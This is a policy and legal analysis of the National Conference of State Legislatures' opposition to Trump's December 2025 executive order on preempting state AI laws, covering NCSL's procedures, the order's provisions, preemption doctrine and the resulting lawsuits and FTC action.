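# The National Conference of State Legislatures against Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws

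## The executive order and the organization that opposed it

On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". The order directed federal agencies to sue states over their laws on artificial intelligence (AI), look for ways to withhold federal grants from those states, and work toward national rules that would override, or preempt, the state ones. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the bipartisan organization of US state legislators and legislative staff, opposed the plan before and after he signed it, using the phrase "partnership, not preemption".

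The administration's main reason for the order was that fifty sets of state rules slow American companies competing with foreign rivals. NCSL and four other groups of state and local officials replied that the order disregarded years of careful bipartisan lawmaking and left federal funding uncertain, in the *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* from the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO). Earlier in 2025, the House had passed a blunter measure, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025).

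### How NCSL takes a position

NCSL's bylaws open membership to the legislatures of the states, the District of Columbia, and the US territories and commonwealths. Individual legislators and staff take part through their legislatures. The organization researches policy, trains legislators and their staff, and lobbies the federal government. Its top offices alternate between the two major parties.

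The bylaws also commit NCSL to protecting states from "unwarranted federal preemption", so it was almost certain to oppose the order. NCSL's *Consent Calendar* (2026) opposes federal preemption in fields far from AI as well, with resolutions defending state rules on cryptocurrency kiosks and on services that advance workers their unpaid wages. The breadth of agreement among the states is more informative than the position itself, because NCSL's voting rule is demanding.

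NCSL can take a public policy position only if three-fourths of the jurisdictions that answered the latest quorum call vote for it. Each jurisdiction has one vote, decided by a majority of its legislators present. Staff cannot vote. According to NCSL's (2025) summary of the policy process, states that abstain still count toward the total, so an abstention has the effect of a no vote. If 40 states answer the call, 30 must vote yes, and 11 can block the position. A position that appealed to only one party's legislators would have trouble passing.

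NCSL considers a proposal twice, first in a standing committee, where legislators from at least ten states must be present, and then at the business meeting of the annual Legislative Summit, where the minimum is twenty states. A proposal can be either a resolution or a policy directive. A resolution lapses at the next Summit unless the members reaffirm it. A policy directive, the formal position that guides NCSL's lobbying of the federal government, stays in force, though the committee must review it at least every four years.

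NCSL replaced its temporary resolution on AI with a lasting directive. NCSL's *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2025), the book of technology proposals for the August 2025 Summit in Boston, contains the proposed directive, which came from Massachusetts representative Angelo Puppolo. Its text "strongly opposes any attempt by Congress, federal agencies or the administration" to preempt state laws on AI. The July 2026 edition, *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2026), lists the same text as an existing directive up for amendment, so the 2025 proposal had evidently passed and was NCSL policy about four months before Trump signed the order. The amended version went onto the 2026 consent calendar, which NCSL reserves for proposals that pass committee unanimously. This is good evidence of agreement across party lines, although each state casts a single vote, which hides any minority within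 its delegation.

NCSL also has a Task Force on AI, Cybersecurity and Privacy. Under the bylaws, task forces and standing committees report to NCSL's executive committee at the start of each two-year cycle on the issues that matter most to states, and those reports guide the organization's lobbying, meetings and grant-funded research. The task force also helps teach legislators about AI. When NCSL released an earlier report on AI regulation in the states, task force member Whitney Westerfield, a Republican state senator from Kentucky, recommended it to policymakers as a guide to a common vocabulary and to the technology's risks and rewards.

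### The state laws at stake

By October 2025, NCSL had tracked 1,033 AI-related bills for the year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025). NCSL's Chelsea Canada estimated that about 100 had become law, PYMNTS (2025) reported. In mid-December, days after the order, LexisNexis (2025) cited an NCSL analysis showing that 40 states had enacted AI laws that year.

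Later counts are higher. An NCSL policy associate told an Arizona House committee that the 2025 total was over 1,200 bills and that roughly 45 states had adopted or enacted at least one measure, according to Citizen Portal's *NCSL policy associate briefs Arizona committee on surge of state AI laws*. That article is a machine-written summary of the hearing, but its bill total fits the full-year count in *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. MultiState counted 1,208 bills introduced and 144 enacted, up from 634 and 99 in 2024.

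Few of these bills would affect a company that builds or sells AI. *The State of State AI*, a report by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, covers only bills that could affect private-sector development and deployment. It counted 210 in 42 states, of which 20 had passed the legislature or become law. Anyone who cites a thousand state AI bills as proof that companies face too many overlapping rules is mostly counting failed proposals and laws on other matters. The smaller figure does not settle the argument, though, because one demanding law in a large state can shape what a company does everywhere.

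NCSL's *AI Legislation Trends Across the States*, a slide deck of 9 September 2025, breaks down the bills by topic. Private-sector use led with 475 bills, followed by government use with 251, criminal use with 195, education with 165 and health with 152. The figures for all topics add up to more than 2,200, about twice the number of bills, so NCSL must have counted many bills under more than one topic.

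Some of the laws put duties on the developers of the most advanced models. The best known is California's SB 53. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) recounts that the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, got it enacted a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier attempt. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Other laws, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, protect people's voices and likenesses from imitation. Still others, in more than ten states, require state agencies to list the AI systems they use and what those systems do.

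State lawmakers continued to introduce AI bills after the order. By 20 March 2026, lawmakers in 44 states and the District of Columbia had introduced over 800 for the new session, according to NCSL tracker data cited in the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). The paper objects that legislators have had little chance to study the costs and benefits of regulating such a new technology.

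### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over state law where the two conflict. Congress can expressly preempt state law in a statute. Courts can also infer preemption, for instance where a company cannot obey both laws or where the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only with authority from Congress. A president has no general power to cancel state laws by executive order, so Trump's order voids none. Its effect depends on the lawsuits, grant conditions and agency proceedings it sets in motion.

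A federal standard can be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. NCSL's AI directive asks for a floor, a "strong baseline of protections" that states can build upon.

The rules on reporting safety incidents show the difference. California requires AI developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. New York's deadline is 72 hours. Suppose Congress passed a law setting a national deadline of 15 days, and a developer covered by all three laws discovered an incident on 1 March.

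If the federal law were a floor, New York's rule would survive because it is stricter, and the developer would have to report to New York by 4 March. California's rule would also survive because it matches the federal one. If a state allowed 30 days, developers would still have to meet the shorter federal deadline.

If the federal law were a ceiling, New York could no longer enforce its 72-hour deadline. The developer would have only one deadline to meet, 16 March, but New York's officials might learn of the incident twelve days later than their legislature had intended. A moratorium would ban states from making or enforcing AI laws for a fixed period. During that period neither state deadline would apply, and the developer would have no deadline unless Congress had set a federal one.

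Whether New York's 72-hour reporting rule could stand alongside a federal 15-day rule would depend heavily on the wording of the federal law. A developer that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines, so it is possible to obey both rules. New York's rule would be preempted only if Congress barred states from setting a shorter deadline, or if a court concluded that a shorter state deadline defeated the federal purpose.

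### What the order directs

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is three pages long and assigns seven tasks.

| Section | Responsible official | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Establish the AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 (30 days) |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 (90 days) |
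| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce, through the Assistant Secretary for Communications and Information | Issue a notice setting conditions on remaining broadband funds | 11 March 2026 (90 days) |
| 5(b) | All executive departments and agencies | Assess whether they may attach conditions to discretionary grants | None |
| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws |
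| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on AI and deceptive practices | 11 March 2026 (90 days) |
| 8 | Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, with the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology | Draft a legislative recommendation to preempt state laws | None |

The AI Litigation Task Force is a Justice Department unit whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. Section 3 of the order suggests two grounds for a challenge and allows any others the Attorney General finds. The first is that existing federal regulations preempt the state law. The second is that the state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. This argument rests on the Dormant Commerce Clause, the court doctrine that bars states from discriminating against or unduly burdening interstate commerce even where Congress has not legislated.

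The test for choosing targets is loose. A law qualifies if it is inconsistent with the policy in section 2, a single sentence about sustaining American "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The order also does not define "onerous". Under section 4, the Commerce Department's list must at least include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers or deployers to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The second category could include incident-reporting laws like California's, if the department judged that a compelled report violated free speech. Commerce may also name state laws that it thinks promote innovation.

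Section 5(a) concerns the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), a federal grant program for internet access run through the states. It makes states with laws on the Commerce list ineligible, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", for non-deployment funds, the BEAD money left after a state has paid for building networks. Section 5(b) is broader, covering discretionary grants across the government and any state AI law that conflicts with the order's policy, whether or not Commerce has listed it. Agencies are to determine whether they may require a state not to enact such a law. A state that already has one could stay eligible by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant runs.

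Section 6, which bears directly on the reporting example, requires the FCC chairman to open a proceeding on a possible national rule for what developers report and disclose about their AI models that would override "conflicting" state laws. The order requires only that the proceeding begin, and it leaves open whether a stricter state deadline would count as conflicting.

Section 7 relies on a more unusual legal theory. The FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices. Under this theory, a developer deceives its customers if it complies with a state law that makes it change an AI model's truthful answers, so the federal ban on deception displaces the state law. The order cites as an example a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which Trump says may push models toward false results. The FTC chairman must issue a policy statement explaining when such preemption occurs, which assumes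 that it sometimes does. The statement would give the agency's reading of the law, which courts need not accept.

Much of this depends on the Commerce list. Without it, the broadband notice has no states to exclude and the FCC chairman's 90-day period does not begin. If Commerce had published the list on the last permitted day, the FCC's deadline would have been 9 June 2026. The Task Force does not need to wait for the list, because the Attorney General may sue over laws that Commerce has not named.

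### Where the exceptions apply

The order contains a short list of state laws to leave alone. The list appears only in section 8(b), which begins "The legislative recommendation" and restricts what that recommendation may propose to Congress. Accounts of the order have often read the list too broadly. For example, *White House Issues Executive Order on State AI Law Preemption*, from the advertising trade body 4As, presents it as a clarification of the limits of federal preemption in general.

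Under section 8(b), the recommendation cannot propose preempting otherwise lawful state AI laws on child safety, computing and data center infrastructure, or a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The data center exception does not cover "generally applicable permitting reforms". The list ends with "other topics as shall be determined", so the two officials drafting the recommendation can exempt more kinds of law.

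Sections 3 to 7 contain no comparable limit. Section 1 calls for a national framework that protects children, but this is a goal for future legislation and does not protect state laws in the meantime. The order allows the officials in charge to spare child-safety laws but does not require them to. If a state restricted what AI chatbots may say to minors, the administration's proposal to Congress would have to leave that law in place, but the Attorney General could sue to strike it down, and the Commerce Department could list it as onerous, which would cost the state its non-deployment funds.

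## What the state legislators argued and what they asked for

NCSL had been opposing federal preemption of state AI laws for about seven months when Trump signed the order. It began with the ten-year moratorium that House Republicans had put into their 2025 budget bill. NCSL (2025) announced on 14 May that it had written to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, objecting that the bill would nullify existing state AI rules as well as block new ones. The letter argued that "legislative flexibility is essential" because the effects of AI on privacy, fraud, work and education were still changing.

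The Senate's version tied BEAD broadband money to compliance with the moratorium, an approach the order later adopted. NCSL's president at the time was Wayne Harper, a Republican leader in the Utah Senate. NCSL (2025) announced on 24 June that he and the executive committee had urged all US senators to reject the provision and work with state leaders without coercion.

Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reports that the proposed ban had shrunk to five years by the final vote. The consumer group Public Citizen estimated that it would have blocked at least 200 state laws, including deepfake bans and rules for autonomous vehicles. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the ban. Opponents of preemption have cited that vote ever since, but it does not show that 99 senators oppose preemption in principle, because Senator Ted Cruz,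 the ban's main advocate, also voted for removal after a compromise collapsed.

Preemption returned in November, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, and a draft of the executive order leaked. NCSL responded to both on 20 November. Its president, Marcus Evans, and president-elect, Barry Usher, who come from different parties, said that overriding state laws by executive action or legislation would "undermine the democratic process" and disregard bipartisan work in the states. MLex's *NCSL says US federal effort to override, restrict state AI regulation* (2025) quotes their call for "partnership, not preemption" instead. NCSL also held a Lobby Day that month, while Congress was still considering the defense bill.

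Congress left preemption out of the defense bill, and Trump signed the order on 11 December. NCSL published an article about the order on 15 December. Four days later, NCSL issued the joint statement with NASCIO, the Council of State Governments, the National League of Cities and the U.S. Conference of Mayors.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy nonprofit, not NCSL, organized the letter that about 290 state legislators sent to Congress during the fight over the defense bill. The legislators signed as individuals. ARI's release, *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, by MacKenzie, gives the total as over 290 from 43 states, but its party breakdown of 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent adds up to 280.

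The United States has about 7,400 state legislators, so fewer than one in twenty signed. Republicans hold more than half of all state legislative seats but made up 37% of the signers. The letter shows that opposition crosses party lines, but NCSL's three-fourths rule is better evidence of how widespread it is. According to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*, ARI gathered 260 signatures against the moratorium in June 2025 and organized another letter in June 2026, which 51 of the same people signed.

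### The objections to the order

NCSL's complaint about democratic process is strongest against the order. Colorado representative Brianna Titone, a Democratic sponsor of the state's law on algorithmic discrimination, told Governing, a magazine on state and local government, that only Congress can preempt state laws. But Evans and Usher made the same complaint about federal legislation, where it is much weaker because voters elect Congress too and the Constitution lets it override the states.

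Supporters of preemption make the reverse argument. In a letter to Congress on 28 January 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote that a few states could end up setting national standards, which "undermines democratic accountability" (R Street, *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, 2026).

A company that sells a chatbot nationwide, for example, may find it cheaper to follow California's rules everywhere than to maintain a separate version for California. People in Ohio would then use a product shaped by legislators they cannot vote out. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Governing that Congress's failure to act does not give any state the authority to regulate in its place.

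NCSL's AI directive defends state laws as reflecting the "unique values, needs and priorities of their communities". That defense is harder to make if California's rules also affect what companies do in Ohio, because Ohio's legislature then loses some of its influence. The joint statement does not address this problem. However, a company that adopts California's rules everywhere is often making a business decision, and Ohio remains free to pass its own law.

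The second objection is that the order weakens protections, because if states stop enforcing their AI laws, Congress has no general AI law to replace them. NASCIO and its co-signers said state laws protect children, workers, mental health, privacy and victims of fraud, among other things. MultiState (2025) agreed that one national standard would be better than many, but noted that no federal framework existed and doubted that Congress could agree on one.

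The coalition answered that existing laws and federal agencies would continue to apply. That is true of fraud, which is illegal with or without AI, but existing laws may not include the new duties that some states have created. South Dakota's first AI law, for example, bans deepfakes meant to influence an election, and a general fraud statute may not cover a fake video of a candidate.

The coalition asked for less than the 2025 moratorium. It wanted Congress to preempt "certain" state laws for a limited period while writing a national framework. The letter does not specify which laws or how long the period should last. A fixed end date would give companies that want a single standard a reason to press Congress to finish the framework before the state laws returned. If Congress kept extending the period, the gap feared by NCSL would become permanent.

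NCSL's third objection, uncertainty over federal money, was correct as soon as Trump signed the order. The Commerce Department had until March 2026 to name the "onerous" laws, but many legislatures convene in January. South Carolina representative Brandon Guffey, a Republican who wrote the letter that ARI organized, planned to introduce a bill on AI chatbots that month, according to Stateline's *States will keep pushing AI laws despite Trump's efforts to stop them* (2025). He could not have told his colleagues whether the state would lose broadband funds if they passed it. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, told Stateline that the order was meant to "chill" oversight of AI. If legislators dropped bills as a precaution, the order could do that without the government withholding any money.

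The joint statement predicted "costly litigation," which was likely because the order set up the AI Litigation Task Force and California officials were already considering a suit. The statement argued that the money and effort spent on lawsuits would be better spent on negotiation. A supporter of the order could reply that lawsuits are the proper way to find out which state laws are unconstitutional.

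### The case for one national rule

The coalition's economic argument is that every new state law imposes a fixed cost, because a company must pay lawyers to read it, decide whether it applies and document compliance. A large firm can absorb this cost more easily than a startup, so a patchwork of rules may protect the biggest companies from competition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made the same argument on the day of the signing in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025).

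The reasoning is sound, but the coalition did not estimate the costs, and it cited the "hundreds" of bills that states had introduced, most of which never become law. The burden also varies widely between laws. Few of the developers that California's SB 53 covers are startups. Colorado's law covers developers of AI systems more broadly, so the complaint is stronger there.

Some Colorado leaders shared that view. The legislature postponed the law's start to June 2026 after talks on protecting innovation stalled. Governor Jared Polis, the Democrat who had signed the law, supported the House moratorium in May 2025, a spokesperson told Bloomberg in comments relayed by Stateline.

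Polis is a governor, and no sitting state legislator has been as prominent on that side. Guffey said he agreed with Trump about not overregulating but thought the federal government had no right to stop him from protecting his constituents. Legislators who have stayed quiet may not all oppose preemption. Most did not sign ARI's letter, and NCSL's state-by-state votes do not show where each of them stands. The disagreement continued in December 2026, when a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate offered competing views at an event covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

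Trump emphasized China, saying at the signing that AI companies needed "one source of approval or disapproval" and that Chinese President Xi Jinping faced no similar restraints. NCSL and its partners accepted that global competitiveness matters but said the way to achieve it was cooperation among all levels of government.

Neither side had much evidence. The Colorado law that the order singles out had not taken effect, so nobody could measure what it cost American companies. "Approval" is also a misleading word for much of what states do. For instance, the incident-reporting rules in California and New York require developers to tell officials about serious failures, but not to get permission before releasing a model. The order targeted state rules but left the national standard to Congress, so it did not create the single source of approval that Trump wanted.

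### What NCSL asked the president to do

The joint statement asked Trump to reconsider the order and to work with state and local governments through an Intergovernmental AI Working Group. The group would look for state policies that could inform a national one, drawing on the expertise of state and local officials while respecting states' rights.

The statement does not specify who would sit on the proposed working group, when it would report or whether federal agencies would have to respond. The group would have let states give their views but not block federal decisions, so the administration could have heard them and still proposed the same preemption. Still, it would have filled a gap in the order, because none of the order's seven tasks requires federal officials to consult the states.

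### Two claims that go too far

NCSL wrote in its 15 December article that the order "would strip states" of powers to protect their residents. That overstates the order's effect, because the order voids no state law by itself.

State legislators disagreed about whether the order would override state laws. South Dakota senator Liz Larson, a Democrat, told Stateline that it would overrule the efforts of states like hers. Titone called it "a bunch of hot air" that had no teeth without an act of Congress. Titone was closer to the law, but she left out the pressure that a threat to funding can exert. The joint statement, four days after NCSL's article, was more accurate in saying that by "attempting to preempt" state laws, the order "risks weakening protections".

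NCSL's article also implies that lobbying delayed the order. The dates are compatible with that, since Trump signed it three weeks after the statement by Evans and Usher, and NCSL's Lobby Day was in November. But MultiState suspected at the time that the draft was leverage to force preemption into the defense bill. That would have given the White House its own reason to wait, and Trump did sign after Congress refused. This explanation is also a guess, but it accounts for the delay without NCSL's lobbying.

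Other groups objected too. NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) appeared in the last week of November. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted by a supermajority to oppose preemption in the defense bill. NASCIO, which represents state technology officials, opposed any order that would take away states' authority to enforce AI laws. Even if these objections slowed the White House down, there is no good way to credit any one group.

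The lobbying may have affected the timing, but it did not remove the order's main instruments. On 26 November, Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, wrote in *Matsui Letter Opposing AI Moratorium and Proposed AI Preemption Executive Order* (Matsui, 2025) that the draft included the litigation task force, the funding threats and the roles for the FCC and FTC. All of them remained in the order Trump signed fifteen days later.

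### The AI directive at the 2026 summit

NCSL restated its position at its Legislative Summit in Chicago on 27–29 July 2026. The two chairs of its technology committee, Washington Democrat Cindy Ryu and Utah Republican Paul Cutler, introduced an amended version of the 2025 AI directive.

The two drafts of the committee's proposals have identical text on preemption, and their AI texts differ by only one word. NCSL's "2026a" draft supports "responsible" federal investment in workforce training, while the "2026b" draft supports "responsible robust" investment. One adjective seems to have been meant to replace the other.

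The version that went to the full membership, on NCSL's consent calendar, has more substantial additions. It calls for holding people accountable for malicious deepfakes, including those used in elections. It adds employment to the government uses of AI that need human oversight, and it adds civil rights problems to the incidents that a proposed voluntary federal database would collect. It also asks that public education campaigns cover the harms AI can cause "without proper guardrails". These additions do not change the passages on preemption.

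NCSL probably adopted the text in the final vote on 29 July, but the posted calendars were prepared before the vote and do not give its result. The proposal had passed committee unanimously, and it does not appear in NCSL's *Debate Calendar* (2026), which lists the items set aside for argument on the floor. Even if the proposal had been defeated, NCSL's position on preemption would have changed little, because the 2025 directive opposes preemption in the same words and would have stayed in force.

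The consent calendar labels the AI text a resolution, which would lapse at the next summit, although the committee had introduced it as a directive. The label is probably a mistake, since the text has headed sections, like the directives on the same calendar, and lacks the "whereas" clauses typical of NCSL resolutions.

The text keeps the 2025 directive's opposition to "any attempt" at preemption. It also calls for federal law to set a baseline of protections for privacy, transparency and human oversight, and for the federal government to require risk evaluations of the most advanced generative AI systems before release. These evaluations would include tests of whether the systems could help someone cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm.

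These positions are consistent if "preempt" means imposing a ceiling on state rules. NCSL could then welcome a federal test of whether a model might help someone make a biological weapon, as long as states could require a stricter one. NCSL also asks for savings clauses, which keep specified state laws in force. A clause protecting stricter state tests would stop a court from inferring that Congress meant to displace them.

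Read literally, however, "any attempt" is too broad, because even the federal floor that NCSL wants would preempt some state laws, such as one excusing local developers from the federal test. NCSL was more precise in its cryptocurrency kiosk resolution, on the same consent calendar, where it said that if Congress sets national rules, it should make clear that states can adopt and enforce stronger protections.

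In the AI text, NCSL also asks for "transition periods". This is slightly at odds with total opposition to preemption, because a state that keeps all its laws unchanged has no obvious need for one. The request makes more sense if NCSL expects states to adjust some of their rules to a federal baseline, or even give up a few.

More importantly, a federal floor would not solve the problem the January coalition complained about, because the most demanding large state could still set the standard for everyone. NCSL accepts that regulation can be burdensome, since it asks for "narrow" federal baselines and reporting rules that "minimize compliance burdens". But those requests apply only to federal rules and would not make state rules more alike.

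In another directive on the consent calendar, NCSL endorses the Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Commission, which states created by agreement among themselves to review life insurance products under uniform national standards. A similar agreement on AI could let a developer file one safety report for all participating states without a federal ceiling. In the AI text, NCSL asks for coordination between the federal government and the states but does not propose such an agreement.

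## Federal lawsuits and agency rules against state AI laws

The joint statement that NCSL signed in December 2025 predicted "costly litigation instead of constructive collaboration". By October 2026 the federal government had taken part in two lawsuits over state AI laws, one in Colorado and one in Minnesota, both started by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. The government's role was smaller than many people had expected from the order, probably in part because the order gave government lawyers no new law to rely on.

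### What a court would need

A judge deciding whether a state law is valid has to test it against the Constitution, a treaty, a federal statute or a regulation that Congress authorized, not against a presidential policy.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had told state courts in a memorandum to give effect to an international court's judgment about Mexican citizens on death row, and Texas refused. The Court held that the memorandum could not override Texas's rules of criminal procedure, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the president that power.

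The administration could instead cite *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with the president's foreign policy. Unlike that policy, however, the AI order is not based on agreements with other governments.

State AI laws stay enforceable until a court or Congress acts, as the law firm ZwillGen noted in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025). The order allows the AI Litigation Task Force to challenge laws that are "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment", a phrase quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). The Attorney General can therefore choose which laws the department challenges, but that judgment does not bind the court.

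### Interstate commerce

The Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) narrowed the Dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, which otherwise looks like a promising basis for a suit because most AI services cross state lines. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in pens too small to turn around in. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. Their trade groups argued that a state may not control business outside its borders, even indirectly. The Court refused to treat that as a general rule, and the challenge failed.

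*Ross* weakens the complaint that California's AI rules end up governing people in Ohio, because that effect alone does not make them unconstitutional.

A challenger could still show that a law discriminates against out-of-state companies, but this would be difficult if the law applies equally to every company doing business in the state. Without proof of discrimination, the challenger would have to show that the law's burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The justices in *Ross* disagreed about how to apply that test, so the outcome of an AI case is hard to predict.

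An AI developer might do better in court than the pork farmers did. A farmer can keep a separate herd for California, but training a separate model for each state would be extremely expensive. This argument works best against laws that require changes to the model itself, and is much weaker against a duty to send a report to a state office.

### Conflict with federal law, and the constitutional claims

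A preemption suit needs a federal rule that the state law conflicts with, and Congress has passed no general AI law. Some older statutes could matter in particular cases. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, for instance, overrides state laws that would hold a website liable for what its users post. Courts have not settled whether it protects a company when its own AI model produces the material. The order refers to "existing Federal regulations", but few of those set requirements for AI developers.

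A state AI law can violate the First Amendment even if there is no federal rule on AI. If a state law restricts speech because of its content, the state must usually show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A court can also strike down a law as overbroad if it covers a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what the state may legitimately ban. Laws that force companies to disclose information also raise First Amendment concerns, though courts are more tolerant of requirements to state plain facts about a product. Courts have not settled how far these protections extend to the output of an AI model.

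Equal protection is a less obvious basis for challenging a state AI law because the Fourteenth Amendment restrains governments, not private companies. A challenger has to argue that the law itself requires or encourages a company's AI system to discriminate, as the Justice Department did in Colorado.

Companies could already bring all of these constitutional claims before Trump signed the order. The order mainly added government lawyers instructed to look for cases.

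### Why the order turned to the FCC and FTC

The shortage of federal rules helps explain the order's instructions to the two commissions. If the FCC adopted a national disclosure standard for AI models, the Task Force could base a preemption suit on that rule.

Congress gave the FCC power over communications by wire and radio, and it is doubtful that this includes what a software developer must report about a model. A federal appeals court rejected a similar attempt in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), after the FCC gave up most of its own regulation of broadband and tried to stop states from regulating it. The court said that the agency could not impose a blanket ban on state rules in an area where it lacked the authority to regulate. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so the FCC's view of its own authority would carry little weight.

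The FTC acted first, though nearly four months late. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The statement is based on Section 5 of the FTC Act, the ban on deceptive practices that the order had invoked. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that the agency said companies might break the law if their chatbots' answers reflected "ideological objectives". Training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers could be a violation.

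Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that a company steering a model's output to comply with a law like Colorado's risks deceiving its customers and facing federal enforcement. If that were right, the company could not obey both the state law and the FTC Act, and the FTC Act would override the state law.

A company could, however, avoid the conflict simply by telling its customers that it adjusts some answers to comply with state law. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, the lawyer Keith Fentonmiller (2026) describes the proposal as treating "undisclosed" shaping of a model's answers as deception, because customers expect the most accurate answer possible. If the company disclosed the adjustments,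 it would be hard to say that it had misled its customers, and it could comply with both laws.

Fentonmiller also objects that the proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer, and that it ignores Supreme Court decisions protecting video games and the editorial choices of online platforms. The second objection is awkward for the administration because the order accuses states of violating the First Amendment by compelling AI companies to speak, while the FTC's proposal would let a federal agency police how those companies shape their models' answers.

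Noble and Tsukayama made a similar complaint for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026). They wrote that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The comment period closed on 31 July, and Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) predicted that the FTC would ignore most of the comments. It is unclear whether the agency has adopted a final version.

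Even a final FTC statement would lack the force of a binding rule on deceptive practices, which requires a slower procedure that includes a chance for a hearing. To test the theory in court, the FTC might have to bring a case against a company for obeying a state law, which would conflict with the goal of relieving AI companies of regulation.

### The Task Force and the missing list

The Attorney General created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, one day before the deadline. The founding memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeats the order's description of the task force's job. The Attorney General or a designated deputy chairs the task force. Its members come from the department's leadership offices, the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division, and the Attorney General can add others. The memo names no state law as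 a target.

In *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, the law firm Baker Botts expected the Commerce Department to first identify the "onerous" state laws and then refer them to the Task Force. The research institute LawAI presumed that Colorado's law would be on the list. But Commerce missed its 11 March deadline and still had not published the list in June. It is unclear whether the department has published it since.

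The delay held up the FCC, whose 90-day period depended on the list, but not the Justice Department, which acted in April against the one state law the order had singled out.

In November 2026 the department announced a second AI task force. According to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026), the new group coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. It is unclear what this means for the older Task Force.

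### Colorado

Colorado's law, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that help make decisions about matters such as mortgages, college admissions and hiring. It required companies that develop or use such systems to make disclosures and guard against algorithmic discrimination, including unintentional discrimination. On 9 April 2026, xAI sued to block the law. On 24 April, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had moved to intervene, which would make the United States a party to the case.

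The department mainly argued that the law violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups. Suppose a lender's AI model approves 60 of every 100 white applicants and 45 of every 100 Black applicants, although race is not one of its inputs. Colorado's law could require the developer to address that gap. On the department's theory, the developer would have to consider race to do so, and the state would be responsible for making the developer discriminate.

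This does not always follow. The developer might find that the gap comes from a variable, such as postal code, that adds little to the predictions' accuracy. The developer could then remove that variable for all applicants without treating anyone differently by race. Federal employment law has also restricted practices with unjustified unequal effects since 1971. If preventing such effects were unconstitutional in itself, part of federal civil rights law could be unconstitutional too. The administration might welcome that result, but a judge would probably be cautious about reaching it.

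The department also challenged an exemption for AI systems used to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains the department's claim that the exemption authorizes intentional differences in treatment without the justification the Constitution requires. This argument is narrower and more plausible, because the exemption does treat some deliberate discrimination more favorably than other kinds. But a court that agreed might strike down the exemption and leave the rest of the law in force.

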